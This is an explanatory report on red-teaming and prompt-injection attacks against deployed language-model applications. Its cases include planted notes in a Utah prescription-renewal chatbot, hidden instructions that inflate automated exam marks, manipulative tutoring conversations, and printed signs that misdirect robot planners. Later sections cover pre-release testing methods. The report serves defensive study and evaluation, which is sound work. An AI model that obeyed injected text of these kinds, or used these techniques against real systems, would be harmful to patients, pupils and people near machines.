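| An attacker could get OxyContin through a Utah renewal | The test provides no evidence of this, and the drug list and physician review should both prevent it |
| The flaws have injured a patient | Neither Mindgard nor the state reports an injury |

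The company's reply addresses only part of the problem with the false note. Pavelle told Axios that all Doctronic programs exclude controlled substances "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". If that is right, a doctor working for Doctronic could not prescribe OxyContin based on the note. But Mindgard claims the same attack would work with any medicine, and most medicines aren't controlled. The limits on Utah renewals don't apply to the note, because it is part of the video service. The state's agreement explicitly excludes Doctronic's other services, and a doctor on a video visit isn't restricted to renewing an old prescription.

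The attack targets the doctor, who is the main protection left when the drug is uncontrolled. According to the instructions Mindgard extracted, physicians are available within 10 to 15 minutes of a booking, which leaves little time to study a note. Doctronic advertises that its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 ordinary telehealth visits, in which the leading diagnosis matched only 81% of the time. A doctor who trusts the 99.2% figure may check a manipulated note less carefully.

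On the other hand, the doctor talks to the patient and probably knows the usual doses, and a pharmacist may question a strange prescription. Mindgard's test can't show how often these people would catch the error (*c* in the harm calculation). Doctronic could estimate this by giving physicians a mix of sound and altered notes in simulated visits and counting how many false doses they accept.

The renewal system can also approve a drug that is on the list and at the right dose but wrong for the patient. Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner apixaban has started to bleed unusually. Surescripts can confirm his prescription but not the bleeding. If he hides it, or if manipulated text leads the model to disregard it, the renewal will pass every check on drug and dose. Few people have a reason to deceive the system this way. Pavelle told MedCity News that he knew of no large black market for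 statins, which are cholesterol drugs. However, the original list also contained a headache medicine with butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, and some patients might well lie to get more of it.

Everyone who has assessed the risk so far has a stake in the result. Mindgard gains customers when a chatbot fails in public, and Doctronic needs regulators to trust its product. MedCity News points out that the physicians who review the renewals are Doctronic employees. Mindgard's stake is more reason to doubt its warnings about renewals, which it didn't test, than its published examples, which Doctronic doesn't dispute. The physicians' employment by Doctronic matters more than Mindgard's stake because their judgements supply most of the pilot's safety data.

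### The medical board objects

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. Associated Press dates the letter to March, perhaps because the head of the AI office had discussed the pilot with the board at its March meeting.

They wrote that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. None of these objections concerned hacking. In July, the Associated Press reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the program.

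The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The argument about physician review is reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't justify the second phase, when patients may take the drug before a physician reviews the renewal.

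In May, the AI office considered whether Doctronic should have to consult each patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy data may not reveal a recent kidney problem, a pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop a drug, but it recommends encouraging access to records rather than requiring it. A requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults, and pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with limited information.

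The memorandum also relies on the claim that the drug list excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. That is hard to reconcile with its proposals to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and to require recent laboratory results for apixaban and two other drugs that affect clotting. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted both provisions removed for renewals.

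Full records would make it harder for a patient to lie about her history, because the software could compare her answers with her doctors' notes. But planted text could reach the model through those notes, as it did in Kearns's tests. If Doctronic connects the records, it will need to test that route as well as the chat.

### What the state changed

By late November, the state had removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital. It gives no reason for butalbital in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It had also made it harder to leave the first phase. The original agreement required 250 patients in total, whereas each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move. (Becker's Hospital Review had already reported a threshold of 250 per class in January, but the signed agreement didn't contain one.)

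The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices and some medical software, has stayed out of the case. In January it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its remit, according to a Politico article cited by Becker's Hospital Review. Doctronic considers its software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts believe the company needed that permission. A version of the Associated Press story on a Utah radio station's site, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), adds that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The state's office says its agreements don't limit the FDA's authority, so the agency could still do so.

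The state has also begun to involve outsiders. State of Utah slides prepared for the medical board mention an independent evaluation of the pilot and third-party checks of the data that Doctronic reports. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that in October officials announced a wider network of evaluators and three new pilots. One of these, from Nolla Health, prescribes acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctronic's pilot had started without either step.

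Evaluators who check whether doctors agree with the software won't necessarily try to deceive it. The office says independent firms will also stress-test the safeguards in its newer diagnosis and treatment pilots. It has not announced results from such a test of Doctronic's renewal system in its status update, its May memorandum or its answers to common questions.

### The pilot's data

About three months after launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its software and its physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. In its comments on Mindgard's report, the office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". That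 may be true, but it doesn't cover attackers.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, later gave more detailed figures. It reported that the software proposed renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those proposals. The software held the other 28% for more information, and physicians considered 31% of these holds too cautious. For 100 typical requests, the results would be roughly as follows.

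| | Physician agrees | Physician disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Software proposes renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Software holds the request | 19.3 | 8.7 |

The 6.5 figure matters most for safety, because without prior review those renewals would have gone to a pharmacy against a physician's judgement. For its newer diagnosis and treatment pilots, the state requires at least 95% agreement before it relaxes review. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of that, although its own agreement lists how often physicians concur as a measure without setting a pass mark. The state's slides describe early data in which reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another, so 91% may be close to the best any system could score. Origo cautions that the figures cover a limited number of cases and depend on the participating physicians' own reports.

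Even a perfect record in the first phase would provide limited reassurance. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, the chance of seeing at least one such case among 250 prescriptions would be:

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The reviewers would therefore miss a danger of that size more than three times out of four. They would be even less likely to learn about attacks, since people renewing a valid prescription rarely have reason to manipulate the software.

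In October, physicians still had to approve every prescription renewal. The agreement's first 12 months ended that month, and the office says any extension needs a decision. In late November, the office still described the pilot in its FAQ but did not say there whether it had granted an extension.

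## What do attacks look like in schools and in physical systems?

The researchers who fooled Doctronic's chatbot were outsiders using it as patients would. In a school, the pupil whom a language model is meant to teach or assess often has the most to gain from fooling it. A robot can be attacked by someone who puts a misleading sign where its camera will see it. Both attacks exploit the same weakness as the letter in the hospital's records, but harm can follow much more slowly in a school and much faster around a robot.

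### Marking a pupil's work

An automated marker uses a language model to score a pupil's answer, given the question and a rubric (a list of what earns marks). The pupil controls only the answer. In an exam, she submits it once, sees only the final mark, and doesn't know the rubric, the model or its instructions. An attack succeeds if the same answer gets a higher mark with some added text than without it.

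*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested this threat model. The researchers collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Five models marked the answers: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The added text had to work on any question, because students rarely know the questions beforehand.

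The researchers produced the text in three ways. They wrote some instructions by hand, such as telling the model to disregard the rubric. They also had another language model write instructions, try them on practice answers and keep whichever raised the scores most. Finally, they inserted 32 invented examples of marked answers, all given full marks regardless of quality.

On average, the added text raised the mark by any amount in 56.9% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model. Each kind of instruction succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, but the invented examples worked much more often.

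The invented examples were the most effective method overall but also the easiest for a person to notice. A pupil would have to submit 32 fake marked answers with her own, which would be hard in a timed exam and obvious to any teacher who opened the file. A short instruction in white type would be harder to notice.

Even when the marking model was warned about injected text, attacks on most models succeeded more than 30% of the time. A separate detection model, PIGuard, worked better, but the invented examples still raised 15% to 23% of marks, depending on the marking model. Those percentages assume that the school can recover the original mark whenever PIGuard catches an attack. The published accuracy figures imply that PIGuard wrongly flagged about four in 1,000 honest answers. In a national exam with 7,500 essays, about 30 honest pupils would be wrongly flagged, so a school should have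 a person read a flagged answer before accusing anyone of cheating.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models mark essays from Estonia's trial national exams. The models' marks mostly fell within the range that human markers gave. However, a model could mark honest essays about as well as a person and still give extra marks for an inserted sentence, so this agreement doesn't show that the models would resist cheating.

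In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two experts mark each essay independently and the pupil gets the average. If their marks differ by more than 30%, a third expert reads the essay. Suppose the exam board replaced one expert with a model, and a sentence inserted into the essay raised the model's mark by 6 points out of 27. If the two marks would otherwise have agreed, they would differ by about 22% of the maximum. If the threshold means 30% of the maximum, no third expert would read the essay, and the pupil's average would rise by 3 points.

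Appeals wouldn't catch marks inflated by cheating, because a pupil who has cheated successfully has no reason to appeal. They do correct marks that are too low. In 2024, 60% of the 96 appeals in the Estonian exam led to a higher mark. To find inflated marks, the board would have to check marks that nobody has appealed, perhaps by having people re-mark a random sample. Karjus and colleagues conclude that people must remain responsible for final marks, partly because EU law classes exam marking as high-risk.

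### Tutors that give too much help

A pupil has more control over a tutoring chatbot than over an exam marker, because she can read each reply and try again. She may want it to do her homework or discuss something a school wouldn't allow. *SHAPE* (2026) argues that whether an answer is safe depends partly on what the pupil already knows. A worked solution might help one pupil check a method she has learned and let another avoid learning it, so a filter that checks only the reply can't always detect whether the tutor has failed.

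*EduZone* (Park, Han et al., 2026) tested ten models in 2,639 school scenarios. Each scenario combined a way a pupil or teacher might use the model, a topic (usually from the curriculum), and one of 28 risks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its safety filters off, played a user with a hidden aim, such as a pupil who wants an essay to hand in as their own work. It tried a single message, a scripted conversation of at least five messages, and a conversation of up to five messages in which it adapted to the replies. An attack succeeded if the tested model gave the user what they secretly wanted, even if it added a warning.

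| Model | Single message | Scripted conversation | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.7% | 26.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 59.0% | 80.5% |
| Average of ten models | 29.9% | 38.3% | 53.6% |

A conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single message does, because the attack counts as successful if any reply is unsafe. Scripted and adaptive conversations are easier to compare with each other, since both contain several messages. The difference between them suggests that a pupil who changes her approach after a refusal is more likely to get an unsafe reply than one who follows a plan.

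The success rate was 80.3% for helping pupils cheat, 33.3% for harmful content in general and 19.7% for sexual content. The high rate for cheating is not very surprising, because these models normally write essays when asked and are unlikely to refuse without instructions from a school.

School products can add such instructions, and Park and colleagues tested several on a smaller set of 260 scenarios. Telling the models that they were educational assistants reduced the success rate only from 41.8% to 37.9%. Adding safety rules and a list of the risks reduced it to 23.0%. A separate filter with the same list reduced it to 11.7%, but this measure does not show whether the filter also blocked legitimate questions.

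The pupils in this experiment were simulated, and Gemini 3.5 Flash both wrote their messages and judged the replies. Its verdicts agreed well with those of two people on 200 sampled replies, but this doesn't show that real pupils ask such things or word them in the same way. *MinorBench* (2025) provides a little evidence from classrooms, through interviews with two science teachers who had tried chatbots with their classes. Both worried about pupils exploring inappropriate topics, and the chatbot sometimes gave explicit answers. One teacher noticed far more inappropriate questions when pupils worked alone than when they worked in groups, where classmates could alert the teacher.

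Tests of general chatbots have found more serious failures. Global News (2025) reports that researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm, sometimes posing as vulnerable teenagers. The group classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. According to Education Week (2025), 47% of the 638 harmful replies led to a further message encouraging harmful behaviour. ChatGPT typically gave a warning first, which might discourage some teenagers but wouldn't stop a determined one.

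There is much less evidence about products sold to schools or pupils than about ChatGPT, which isn't a tutoring product. ArnoldIT's *AI and Kids* (2025), a blog post, repeats a Forbes report that a tutoring app called SchoolGPT gave a tester instructions for making fentanyl. This second-hand account describes a single result and omits how often the app refused, so it shows at most that a tutoring app in use can fail badly.

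### What student records could reveal

Teachers also use language models, sometimes for tasks that involve sensitive information. Park and colleagues list uses including reviewing pupils' performance, writing to parents, and supporting pupils who have special educational needs or are refugees. An assistant that does all this might read marks, diagnoses and details of a family's immigration status. A school can't undo the leak of a pupil's diagnosis the way it can correct a wrong mark, and a leaked record could cause a child trouble for many years.

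Suppose an assistant writes feedback on essays and can also open the class's records. A pupil could hide an instruction in her essay asking for her classmates' marks, and the assistant might include them in her feedback. An outsider could try the same attack by hiding an instruction in a worksheet that a teacher downloads. The assistant needs only the question, the rubric and the pupil's essay to write feedback, so the school could prevent both leaks by giving it access to nothing else.

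In *EduZone*, attacks involving privacy and data misuse succeeded 16.8% of the time. This category includes copyright violations, which had a 7.9% success rate, so the rate for personal data alone must be higher. These tests measured whether a model would help someone obtain or reveal personal information. They didn't connect the model to a school's records and try to extract them, so they can't show how often a real school assistant would leak them.

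### Signs that misdirect robots

In a robot, a language model often works as a planner. A vision-language model takes a camera image and a command such as "put the fruit in the blue basket" and produces a plan, which ordinary control software turns into movements. If the plan is wrong, the robot may drop something, hit someone or drive into an obstacle.

In early attacks on robots controlled by language models, the attacker needed a way to give the robot commands. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) credits Robey and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2024, with a jailbreaking method called RoboPAIR. It automatically generated prompts that made these robots misbehave, both in simulation and on real machines. A sign only needs to be visible to the robot's camera, so a passer-by can use one to attack a robot without touching it or breaking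 into its software.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed such signs for drones and cars. Their attacker can't see inside the model but knows its task and instructions, and can test signs on it in advance. Since the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see, the same sign has to work in many photographs. The researchers therefore searched for the design π that maximised this count:

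Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here, g adds the sign to photograph Iᵢ, f is the model's output given its instructions p, and yᵢ is the command the attacker wants. The bracketed expression is 1 when the model gives that command and 0 otherwise. A language model first suggested wordings and learned from the ones that failed. A search program then chose the best combination of wording and colours.

The researchers tested the printed signs on a small robot car with another car parked in front of it. The correct command was to stop, and the attacker wanted the car to proceed. They photographed the scene with the car's camera under different lighting and with the sign in different places.

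| Share of wrong "proceed" commands | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.28% | 17.40% |
| Sign on the car in front | 87.76% | 54.29% |
| Sign beside the route | 92.50% | 42.14% |

These figures count wrong commands, not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that the car could hit something but still cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In the test without an attack, the researchers removed both the sign and whatever held it, so also testing a blank or irrelevant sign would have made the comparison stronger.

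In a separate simulation, a drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the other roof in 92% of runs when a sign there said it was safe. The sign's wording affected the result more than its appearance did. In tests of GPT-4o on still images from a similar landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and choosing the colours as well raised this to 72.75%.

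Samarakoon and colleagues did include an irrelevant note, a friendly greeting, alongside 20 attacks. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with one of the notes printed below the baskets, and asked a model where a robot arm should put things. They tested each of the 21 notes with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the command, and ran each combination ten times on each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, making 5,670 trials.

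The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini and 5.0% on Qwen. The greeting never caused the error, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary labels. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, a system update or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

More detailed instructions sometimes made the robot easier to fool. Notes with an invented sorting rule always failed when the command only named the correct basket. When the command explained the sorting rule, there was a rule for such notes to replace, and they succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o.

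The 5,670 trials provide less evidence than their number suggests. The researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers most consistent, so ten repetitions of the same picture and command provide little more evidence than one or two. Each model saw only 180 different combinations of attack, arrangement and command. The robot arm also never moved during the tests, and the errors would only have put plastic fruit in the wrong basket. The results show that a note can change a plan, but measuring how often a changed plan injures a person would require tests with moving robots.

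Both studies used older models, so these figures may not apply to current ones, which may resist attacks better. *EduZone* found large differences even among models tested in the same year, so a robot's builder should test the model the robot will use.

### Robots still need to read

The simplest defence Samarakoon and colleagues tried was to cover all text in the picture before the model saw it. None of the 5,400 attacks in the basket test succeeded against it. A robot that sorts plastic fruit could work without reading text, but one that delivers medicines in a hospital would need to read the labels. They also tried telling the model to ignore text in the scene. This cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini by 99%, but GPT-4o still followed some notes every time when the command explained the sorting rule.

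*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two demonstrations with a real robot arm controlled through GPT-4o. In the first, a user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note warning that the paint was wet. The model ignored the note and issued the command to move the toy. In the second, the model mistook unrelated words in a nearby artwork for a safety warning and refused the request. The paper's proposed defence handled both cases correctly, though two demonstrations can't show how reliable it is.

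Because of these opposite errors, blocking signs would not solve the problem. A worker may hold up a sign because the traffic lights are broken, and a car that ignored it could kill someone. Burbano and colleagues point out that a robot in a private home could accept instructions only from the household, but a car on a public street can't know beforehand who will have a good reason to direct it. The car therefore has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, and current models do this unreliably.

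### Language models in plants and power grids

Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the switches in a power grid. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

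The guidance uses "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people or property. It gives this advice because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. It lists prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk. A waterworks should therefore keep a language model away from safety decisions even if nobody attacks it, and the possibility of attack strengthens the case.

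The guidance doesn't rule out language models. It distinguishes the equipment that runs a plant from the business network where staff plan and analyse the work. Simpler predictive models are common near the equipment, for example to detect unusual vibration in a generator. Operators usually run language models on the business network, using data copied from the plant.

CISA recommends sending that data out without giving the AI system lasting access back into the plant's network. A model that can only read a copy of the pump data can't turn off a pump, even if an attacker fools it. But a line planted in a contractor's report could still lead the model to tell an engineer that an alarm is false, and the engineer might believe it. CISA addresses this partly by recommending that operators train staff to check AI output against other sensors and to keep the skills to run the plant by hand.

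It also advises operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should try new systems on test equipment before connecting them to a working plant, and attack them regularly to find weaknesses. It warns that when AI directly influences equipment, problems can grow before an operator notices them. Human approval is therefore less useful if the machine has already started to move and the person can only watch.

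The guidance is voluntary and based on the agencies' judgement, so it doesn't show how often attacks on language models would succeed in a plant. The sign experiments can't show this either, because they tested cameras on small robots and simulated vehicles. The advice is still sensible, since an operator can use a language model to summarise maintenance reports without letting it decide whether a boiler is safe.

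### How these domains differ from healthcare

| | Healthcare | Schools | Robots and industrial plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Patients who want a drug, and outsiders who want data or influence over treatment | Often the pupil using the product, and sometimes outsiders who want records | People who can place a sign, give commands or reach the plant's data |
| How fast harm follows | Minutes to months, depending on the drug and whether anyone reviews it | Weeks for an unfair mark, but possibly the same day for unsafe advice | Seconds for a moving machine, longer for bad maintenance advice |
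| Who can intervene | Nurses, doctors, pharmacists and sometimes the patient | Teachers, other markers and classmates, but often nobody at home | Operators if they have time, and automatic safety equipment |
| Whether the error can be undone | A prescription can be cancelled, but an injury may be permanent | A mark can be corrected, but a leaked record or self-harm can't be undone | A misplaced object can be moved, but an injury or explosion can't be reversed |

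A single pupil is usually a weaker attacker than a criminal who wants hospital records, but a school may have hundreds of pupils who all want higher marks. If one pupil finds a sentence that raises her mark, she can quickly send it to the whole class. Suspicious marks may then appear across the year group, which helps the school notice the attack. A patient who finds a way to get opioids has a strong reason to keep it secret, so that attack may be harder to notice.

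Time to intervene matters most around moving machines. At walking speed, about 1.4 metres per second, a robot car three metres from an obstacle will hit it in about two seconds. In the hospital example, the refill request waited from Sunday evening until Monday morning, which gave the nurse time to read the record and phone the patient. Nobody could make such checks in two seconds, so the car needs a protection that works without a person or a language model, such as a distance sensor that cuts the motor and isn't affected by false signs.

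Schools have more time than either to correct an error, at least in marking. An exam board that keeps the scripts can mark them again months later, although by then a university may have given the student's place to someone else. A tutoring chatbot can cause harm much faster. A teenager who asks it about self-harm late at night may get an answer that no adult sees until it is too late, so the school's protections need to work as fast as a robot's.

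## How is an application tested adversarially before release?

Adversarial testing before release means attacking an application while nobody depends on it, so that its developers can fix what fails. To test the refill assistant, the hospital must decide exactly what to test, choose which attacks to prioritize, carry them out, judge the results, make repairs and attack again. Choices at each stage can change the reported attack success rate severalfold, so two honest teams could test the same assistant and publish very different numbers.

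### Fixing the version and the scope

The hospital should first record the model's exact version, the system prompt, the documents available for retrieval, the tools and their permissions, the filters and the memory settings. Changing any of these can alter the test results. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the hospital should ask for a fixed version.

Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, found that failures don't always recur. At a workshop in August 2024, 46 people looked for realistic clinical questions that led chatbots to give harmful answers, and reported 32. When the organisers put the questions to the same models two to four months later, 27 of the 37 failures recurred (participants had reported some questions on more than one model). A supplier may have changed its model in the meantime, but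 a model can also answer the same question differently by chance. On Mistral 7B, an open model that nobody could update remotely, only three of six failures recurred, so chance or different settings probably explain some of the changes. The hospital should therefore run each attack several times.

The workshop's organisers planned it with a published checklist that covers existing safeguards, criteria for success, the testing team's blind spots and acceptable risk. They said the acceptable risk depended on the clinical workflow, which was a reasonable answer for general chatbots. The hospital has a particular workflow in mind and should set its limit before it sees any results, because a failure rate of 3% will look more acceptable once it has announced a launch date.

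The threat model for the assistant already names the attackers, such as a patient with an ordinary account and an outsider who can get a letter into the record. The test plan specifies how much time the testers have, how many attempts they may make and what they know. The hospital should probably give the testers the system prompt, since a real attacker may be able to extract it and withholding it would mostly waste the testers' time.

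### Ranking attacks with a tree

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it underneath. At an OR node, any one branch is enough, while at an AND node the attacker needs all of them. If the branches are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of success is:

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew an attack tree for interfering with medical treatment. It has five main branches: prompt injection, badly managed sessions, errors in the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and interception of the patient's web session. Model poisoning is an AND node because the attacker needs all three of its conditions: access to the training data, a model still in training, and weak screening. They scored each risk by its easiest path and left defences for later work. An attack-defence tree would also include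 the defences and the ways around them.

Here is a small example for the refill assistant. The attacker's goal is to get a wrong drug or dose into the nurse's queue, either by planting a letter or by typing a false claim into the chat. All the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Planted letter | False claim in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| The text gets past the first screening | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The orchestrator gives it to the model | 0.6 | 1 |
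| The model proposes the wrong drug or dose | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| The output filter lets the proposal through | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All four steps succeed | 7.2% | 16% |

An attacker who tries both once succeeds with probability 1 − (0.928 × 0.84), or about 22%.

Suppose stricter screening of outside letters cuts the first probability for letters from 0.5 to 0.1. The probability for the letter path falls to 1.4%, but the total falls only to about 17%, because patients can still type false claims. A conventional program that compares every proposal with the medication list would help more, because it checks proposals from both paths. If it blocked 90% of the wrong proposals that get past the filter, then even without the stricter screening, the probabilities would fall to 0.7% for the letter path and 1.6% for the patient path, and the total to about 2.3%.

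An attacker could respond by trying to get a false dose into the medication list, which the program treats as correct. If half of all planted letters reach the record and a clerk copies the false dose into the list from 4% of those, this path succeeds 2% of the time. It is now the most likely of the three paths to succeed, so the testers should examine how entries get into the list. The hospital had planned to count an attack as successful if the program proposed something that the record doesn't support, but the false dose would now be in the record. It should instead count any proposed drug or dose that no clinician ordered.

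These calculations are only as accurate as the guesses used in them. Multiplying the probabilities may also understate the risk, because the steps may not be independent. For example, wording that works against the model may also work against a filter built on a similar model. The tree is still useful for deciding where to start, and the hospital can replace its guesses with measured rates as results come in.

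### Attacks that experts write

People who know medicine can think of failures that a security specialist would miss, and they can recognise a bad answer. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 people in teams that each included at least one doctor and one computer specialist. The teams wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 with internet access and, later, GPT-4o. Two medical students reviewed every response, and a third settled disagreements.

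The reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate, and about half of these contained factual errors. They flagged 71 responses (4.7% of the total) as unsafe, meaning that someone who followed them could come to harm.

The models' answers often depended on how a participant asked. When asked whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place, the models answered no. But when a participant asked GPT-4 for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, it wrote the letter. A tester who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model handled privacy correctly. At the workshop that Balazadeh and colleagues describe, participants gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and it reported that the spine was much straighter in the second.

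Neither event tested what an attacker could do. Chang and colleagues told participants not to add hostile commands that wouldn't occur in real care, and Balazadeh and colleagues assumed that clinicians using the models meant well. The hospital could instead give a similar team an attacker's goal. A pharmacist on that team, for example, would know which wrong dose of a blood thinner a busy nurse might overlook.

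The workshop can't provide a failure rate because participants recorded harmful answers but not adequate ones. What both events found also depended on who came. Only 18 of the 46 people at the workshop said they had a clinical background, and many specialties had nobody there.

### A fixed set of scenarios

A fixed set of scenarios lets the hospital give every model and every new version the same test. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 690 scenarios, drawn at random from 1,500 that three clinicians had prepared. The scenarios covered nine areas, including medical errors, privacy and bias. Some contained deliberate complications, such as missing context, conflicting details or a change in the patient's ethnicity. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are the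 results for six of the models.

| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest average but failed at least one scenario completely. Such a failure barely changes the average, because replacing one perfect answer out of 690 with a zero lowers it by only 0.0014. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had a far lower average, but its worst answer scored as high as GPT-5's worst.

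Feier and colleagues conclude that hospitals should pay more attention to variation and to the worst answers than to the average. That is reasonable, but the lowest score is an unreliable measure. It depends on a single answer, which might be better or worse on another run, and it can only stay the same or fall as testers add scenarios. Comparing one model's lowest score from 100 scenarios with another's from 690 would therefore favour the model with the shorter test. A hospital would learn more by reading every answer that failed badly and counting how many could have injured someone.

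Averages across subjects can also hide a weak area. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the six best general models all averaged above 83% safe responses, but each responded safely less than half the time on privacy and impersonation. If the refill assistant had the same weakness, it would often respond unsafely when a patient asked for someone else's records.

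The ranking by Feier and colleagues also calls for caution. They all work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical AI, and they don't say who makes X-BAI, the model that came first. GPT-5, which came second, did the initial scoring. Because the questions stay the same, developers can train their models to answer them, and a higher score may then be weak evidence of how a model handles anything else.

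### Automated attackers

An automated attacker can keep changing a question until the model fails. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built such a system, called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), to test robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. They use "jailbreak" much more broadly than usual, to mean any wrong, unsafe or altered answer that an attack produces.

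For robustness, they began with questions from MedQA, the exam benchmark, and kept 100 that each model had answered correctly. Another model then chose among six ways to rewrite each question:

- replace the correct option with a statement that none of the options is correct
- reverse the question, so that it asks which treatment is *not* appropriate
- add more wrong options that look plausible
- insert irrelevant details, such as a relative's illness
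- add sentences that favour a wrong answer, for example by claiming that colleagues prefer it
- change a number to an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and add an option saying that the text contains false information

The attacking model received the tested model's earlier answers and could combine methods or switch to another. It had up to five rounds and stopped as soon as the tested model gave a wrong answer. The median model failed 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed 69%.

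The 94% figure counts a model as having failed even if it resisted four rewrites and failed only the fifth, so it is not the chance that a single attack works. Some of the rewrites also resemble harder exam questions more than attacks. Reversing the question was the most effective single method, succeeding 60% of the time on average. However, the model had to select every correct option in the reversed question to get credit, and few patients ask for a complete list of unsuitable treatments. Sentences that favour a wrong answer are more relevant to the hospital because a planted letter could easily contain them.

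Mistakes in the rewritten questions can inflate the result too. When doctors checked samples, they found 96% of the reversed questions valid, but only 86% of those with extra options. Suppose 5% of rewrites have a wrong answer key. A perfect model given five rewrites would be marked wrong at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The attacking model checks its own rewrites, which should catch some of these mistakes.

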